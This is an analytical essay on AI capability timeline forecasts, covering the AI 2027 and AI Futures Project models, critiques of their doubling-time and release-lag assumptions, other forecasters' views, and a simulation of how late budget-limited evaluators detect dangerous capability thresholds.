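*AI 2027* is about what happens inside AI companies, so its forecast needed a correction for the lead that internal models have over released ones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would first have a "superhuman coder". Such a system would have to use 5% of the company's computing power to run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

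The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends it with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. It then adds time to make the coder fast and cheap enough, allows for AI speeding up research in the meantime, and subtracts the gap between internal and public models. They gave this gap a median of 1.2 months and an 80% range of 0.25 to 6 months.

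Subtracting a fixed number of months correctly adjusts for a constant lag. The median also looks reasonable compared with the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its restricted release. But the relevant lag is the one when a superhuman coder arrives, which could be much longer if companies keep such systems for their own research.

The subtraction doesn't change the doubling time, so any bias from changing lags stays in the forecast. The doubling time is also by far the larger source of uncertainty. Jurkovic's target of 250 hours is ten doublings from 15 minutes. The model's 80% range for the doubling time runs from 2.5 to 9 months, so ten doublings would take 25 months at the low end and 90 months at the high end.

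Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar allowance for spending. They count a task as done only if the AI is at least as fast and cheap as a person. They estimated that models were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average on METR's tasks, so they cut the time for making the coder fast and cheap from 6.9 months to 4. This again corrects only the level. If developers achieved part of the rapid progress of 2024 by spending a larger share of the human cost on each task, a doubling time of 4.5 months is too short for progress at a fixed share, and the forecast date is too early.

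### Why a shrinking gap means slower progress

The original forecast also used the gap between the end of pretraining and release as a reason to expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. OpenAI had reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining ended, while xAI released Grok 3 after only one. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that accounting for this shrinking gap would tilt the trend further towards superexponential growth.

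*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, raised two objections. First, METR tested the released GPT-4, which was probably better than the version OpenAI had when pretraining ended, so the score may not apply to the earlier date. Second, if it does apply, moving GPT-4 back by seven months and Grok 3 by only one puts more time between them, so the true pace is slower than the chart shows, which is the opposite of what the argument was meant to show.

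The two models, for example, were released 23 months apart, in March 2023 and February 2025, but their pretraining ended 29 months apart. If the doubling time over that period is 4 months when calculated from release dates, the true figure is 5 months. The 2,000-hour horizon is then 37 months away instead of 29.5. Even after subtracting a one-month lead, it arrives almost seven months later than in the uncorrected forecast.

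Treating the shrinking gap as evidence of superexponential growth makes the forecast date earlier. In the superexponential version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the time to reach 2,000 hours falls from 29.5 months to about 22.

titotal also redrew METR's chart with a lag that fell from seven months to one. The adjusted curve rose less steeply at the end and bent upwards less. titotal concluded that if the lags fell recently, the correction would probably remove a little of the recent speed-up. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

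He and Jurkovic still gave superexponential growth probabilities of 45% and 40%, respectively, because they had other reasons to expect it. For example, they thought going from one-month to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

If growth is superexponential, some measurement errors matter much less. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months if the first takes 4.5. An error in the starting horizon then has little effect, while an error in the first doubling time still changes the whole wait in proportion. titotal describes a reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland replies that anyone who lowers the starting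 horizon that much should also lower the probability of superexponential growth.

### The three anchors of the 2026 model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model, and it updated the new one in August 2026. The new model forecasts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI system that the leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The model projects *effective compute*, which combines the computing used for training with improvements in software, and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder needs. It has three ways of making this estimate, which the group calls anchors.

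The first anchor, the time horizon, keeps both biases because its dates are release dates and its scores depend on METR's budgets and tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and lists the switch to METR's new task suite first among the reasons. The new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which on its own brings the date of a 2,000-hour horizon forward by eight months. AI Futures Project also doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

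It therefore gives most weight to the second anchor, coding uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. He puts the present uplift at 2, so uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At his five-month doubling time, that takes 21 months, or from August 2026 to May 2028. The next table shows how this period changes with the present uplift and the doubling time.

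| Present uplift | Wait if (uplift − 1) doubles every 2 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 months | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 9 months | 13 months |

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, and METR considers it too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The group's re-dating of Mythos Preview lengthens the doubling time from 2 months to 3.5, which shifts the forecast by about six months if the present uplift is 2.

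Release lags hardly affect this anchor, because the staff answer about models they already use. An evaluator's token cap doesn't affect it either. But growth in spending does, because if engineers run more agents for longer each year, the uplift they report includes the resulting gain, as it would under the best-setting rule.

The anchor is also questionable because some of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and different averages. The 1.25 for September 2025 is a median among Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a different poll. The choice of target matters less. The full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds only 0.7 doublings, or 3.5 months at Kokotajlo's pace.

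For its third anchor, revenue, the group fits the leading developer's annualised revenue to its ECI score, finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Customers pay mainly for released models, so the release lag still affects this measure. They also pay for inference, so revenue rises when they buy more computing per task, even if the models are no better. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing that goes to inference.

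Revenue, like capability charts, can seem to accelerate when the lead passes from one company to another. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic to slow down and uses a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year.

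All three anchors give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the anchors share one model of how computing and research effort will grow, and the same people chose the parameters for all of them. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own uplift parameters.

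The group also checks its forecasts by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario, and estimates that real progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This check used to mix the two kinds of date, because the group graded one estimate of research uplift against the scenario's predictions for both public and internal models. The group now estimates uplift separately for each.

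### What forecasters assume about the rate since 2024

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Position in 2026 | Assumption about the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | median for the Automated Coder in mid-2028, as of the spring | it lasts, then rises as AI automates research |
| Todd | something like AGI in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerates | it lasts |
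| Greenblatt | median for "AI R&D parity" in early 2031 | partly a one-off in 2025, but other causes make 2026 faster |
| Ord | METR's trend gives dates that are too early for anyone on a budget | partly a result of higher spending |
| Naam | horizons extrapolated from index scores are too long for real research | the converted scores overstate progress in real work |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt defines AI R&D parity as the point at which the leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

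Todd expects the trend since 2024 to continue and doubts that Mythos Preview started a faster one. On Anthropic's index, the model looked like six months of progress in two. Todd adds that if the full release comes a month later, the same progress would have taken three months, lowering the ratio of progress to elapsed time from 3 to 2. He thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't repeat at the same rate.

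He also cites an outside estimate, converted from Anthropic's scores, that the model would get about 161 on Epoch's public index. A reader's comment attributes the conversion to Ramez Naam. A score of 161 is less than two points above the trend line for reasoning models on the day Anthropic announced the model, or about six weeks of progress. The jump looks smaller on Epoch's index partly because the trend line includes models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had been behind them.

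Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Anthropic's later models kept the lead that Mythos Preview had gained, but progress returned to roughly its earlier rate. This favours his forecast of three to four years over the forecast of one to two.

Greenblatt's forecasts show how much reinterpreting the same period can change a prediction. Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he thought that year's faster progress could be a one-time bump, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days afterward. His resulting forecast, published by Redwood Research, was two-week horizons around the start of 2028. If two weeks means 80 working hours, a 4-month doubling time starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach that point in January 2027, a year earlier.

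By the spring of 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at about 106 days (3.5 months) instead of 135 days. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected 2026 to be slower than 2025, because he attributed some of the 2025 gains to easy early successes in reinforcement learning and to spending a larger share of what a human would cost. He still thinks both played a part, but he now expects a substantial increase in training compute to make 2026 faster. Several new models had also done better than he expected.

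If the faster rate is temporary, the forecast depends on how much longer it lasts. A year at a doubling time of 4 months gives three doublings, which would take 21 months at the older rate of one every 7 months. Each further year at the faster rate therefore brings a distant target forward by nine months. If much of the gain comes from longer reasoning, as Toby Ord argues, progress would slow once spending on each task can no longer grow as quickly. If the gain comes from training compute, as Todd suggests, it would also be temporary, but each answer wouldn't become more expensive unless the larger model costs more to run.

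Naam's objection to horizons converted from index scores affects the forecast date even if the slope is right. If the true horizon for research work is a tenth of the converted one, 3.3 more doublings are needed, which adds 13 months at a doubling time of 4 months.

Public charts can also understate internal progress, especially if lags grow. Suppose the true doubling time is 4 months and the lag rises from 2 months to 8 over the 29.5 months that internal models take to reach a 2,000-hour horizon. The horizon of public models would then seem to double every 4.8 months. A forecaster who relies on that rate and ignores the lead would expect the milestone 35.5 months after the first release, but the developer would reach it internally 8 months earlier. The AI Futures forecasts are for internal models, and since August they have assumed that companies go as fast as they technically can. Pauses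 like OpenAI's in 2026 could therefore make the real dates later even if the estimated rate was right.

### Which disagreements better data would narrow

Dating models by their development and testing them at equal budgets would narrow the disagreement over the rate since 2024. This would help considerably, because a doubling time of 4 months instead of 7 makes the 2,000-hour date 22 months earlier. Better surveys of present uplift would also help. At Kokotajlo's growth rate, the uplift forecast is 13 months if present uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

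Such data wouldn't show what horizon an AI needs to automate coding. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was 1.5 working months, and Lifland's was ten working years. Those targets are 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at their shared doubling time of 4.5 months. Two people using the same scores and dates could therefore make forecasts more than two years apart. With superexponential growth from the original 15-minute horizon, the difference shrinks to about eight months, because the later doublings take so little time.

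Part of this disagreement is still about measurement. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work if the best people, with strong incentives, set the human times. He raised it 20-fold, to ten years, to allow for METR's tasks and its way of timing people. Greenblatt estimates that current horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and sees no sign that this gap is growing rapidly. If the gap stays that small at longer horizons, Lifland's allowance is probably too large, but nobody can check this yet.

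The choice of tasks can matter even more. Greenblatt estimates that in March 2026 public models already had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas, if the models could spend as much as a person would cost. That range includes the 2,000-hour target. He estimates that horizons on such tasks are about 20 times those on METR's suite, a difference of 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at one doubling every 4 months. An AI model can write its own tests for these projects and keep correcting its mistakes, so a few bad decisions don't ruin the result.

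AI research includes some work of this kind, such as building internal tools to a precise specification. But Greenblatt thinks that much of the rest requires expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try, which is improving more slowly. Even with more precise horizons for both kinds of task, we wouldn't know how much progress on the first kind would speed up research that also depends on the second.

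In 2025 Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed on two points that illustrate the difference. Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that horizons would grow much faster than exponentially before models could do one-month tasks 80% of the time, and Kokotajlo gave about 35%. Longer tests could settle this disagreement as models approach the one-month mark. Greenblatt also expected about two more years between that mark and the full automation of research engineering, a longer gap than Kokotajlo expected. A horizon chart can't show the length of this gap, because the gap depends on what models still can't do after they reach the mark.

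### How late evaluators notice

People who rely on outside tests learn that a model has passed a dangerous level of ability only after it has done so. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how long this delay lasts when evaluators can't afford all the tests they need.

The simulation uses METR's older doubling time of seven months to predict, at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, how likely a model is to succeed at tasks of each length. Bova estimates from METR's data that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation ranges from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. An evaluator with less money leaves out the longest tasks first. Because those are the most expensive, halving the budget removes only the tasks longer than about half the maximum length.

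The evaluator wants to know when the model's horizon passes 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. Bova compares two ways to detect this. The first fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR does. The second, meant to represent common practice, adds up the success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, and checks whether the total has reached a fixed threshold.

The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted total worked well only with close to the full budget. With less, it crossed its threshold late, and as the budget shrank, a growing share of runs did not cross it by 2030. The hardest tasks add most to the total, so if they are left out, a model can pass the dangerous level without reaching the required score.

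The test favours the logistic method because the simulated successes follow a logistic curve. Real models may do better or worse on long tasks than their results on shorter ones suggest. Bova's budget also limits which tasks the evaluator runs, whereas a token cap limits every attempt and so shortens the horizon estimated by the logistic fit. If the cap halves the measured horizon and the doubling time is four months, even the logistic method detects the crossing four months late.

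The release lag adds to this delay. If the developer also withholds the model for two months, outsiders learn of the ability six months after it first existed. By then, the developer's best internal model has a horizon 2.8 times as long as the one outsiders were watching for.
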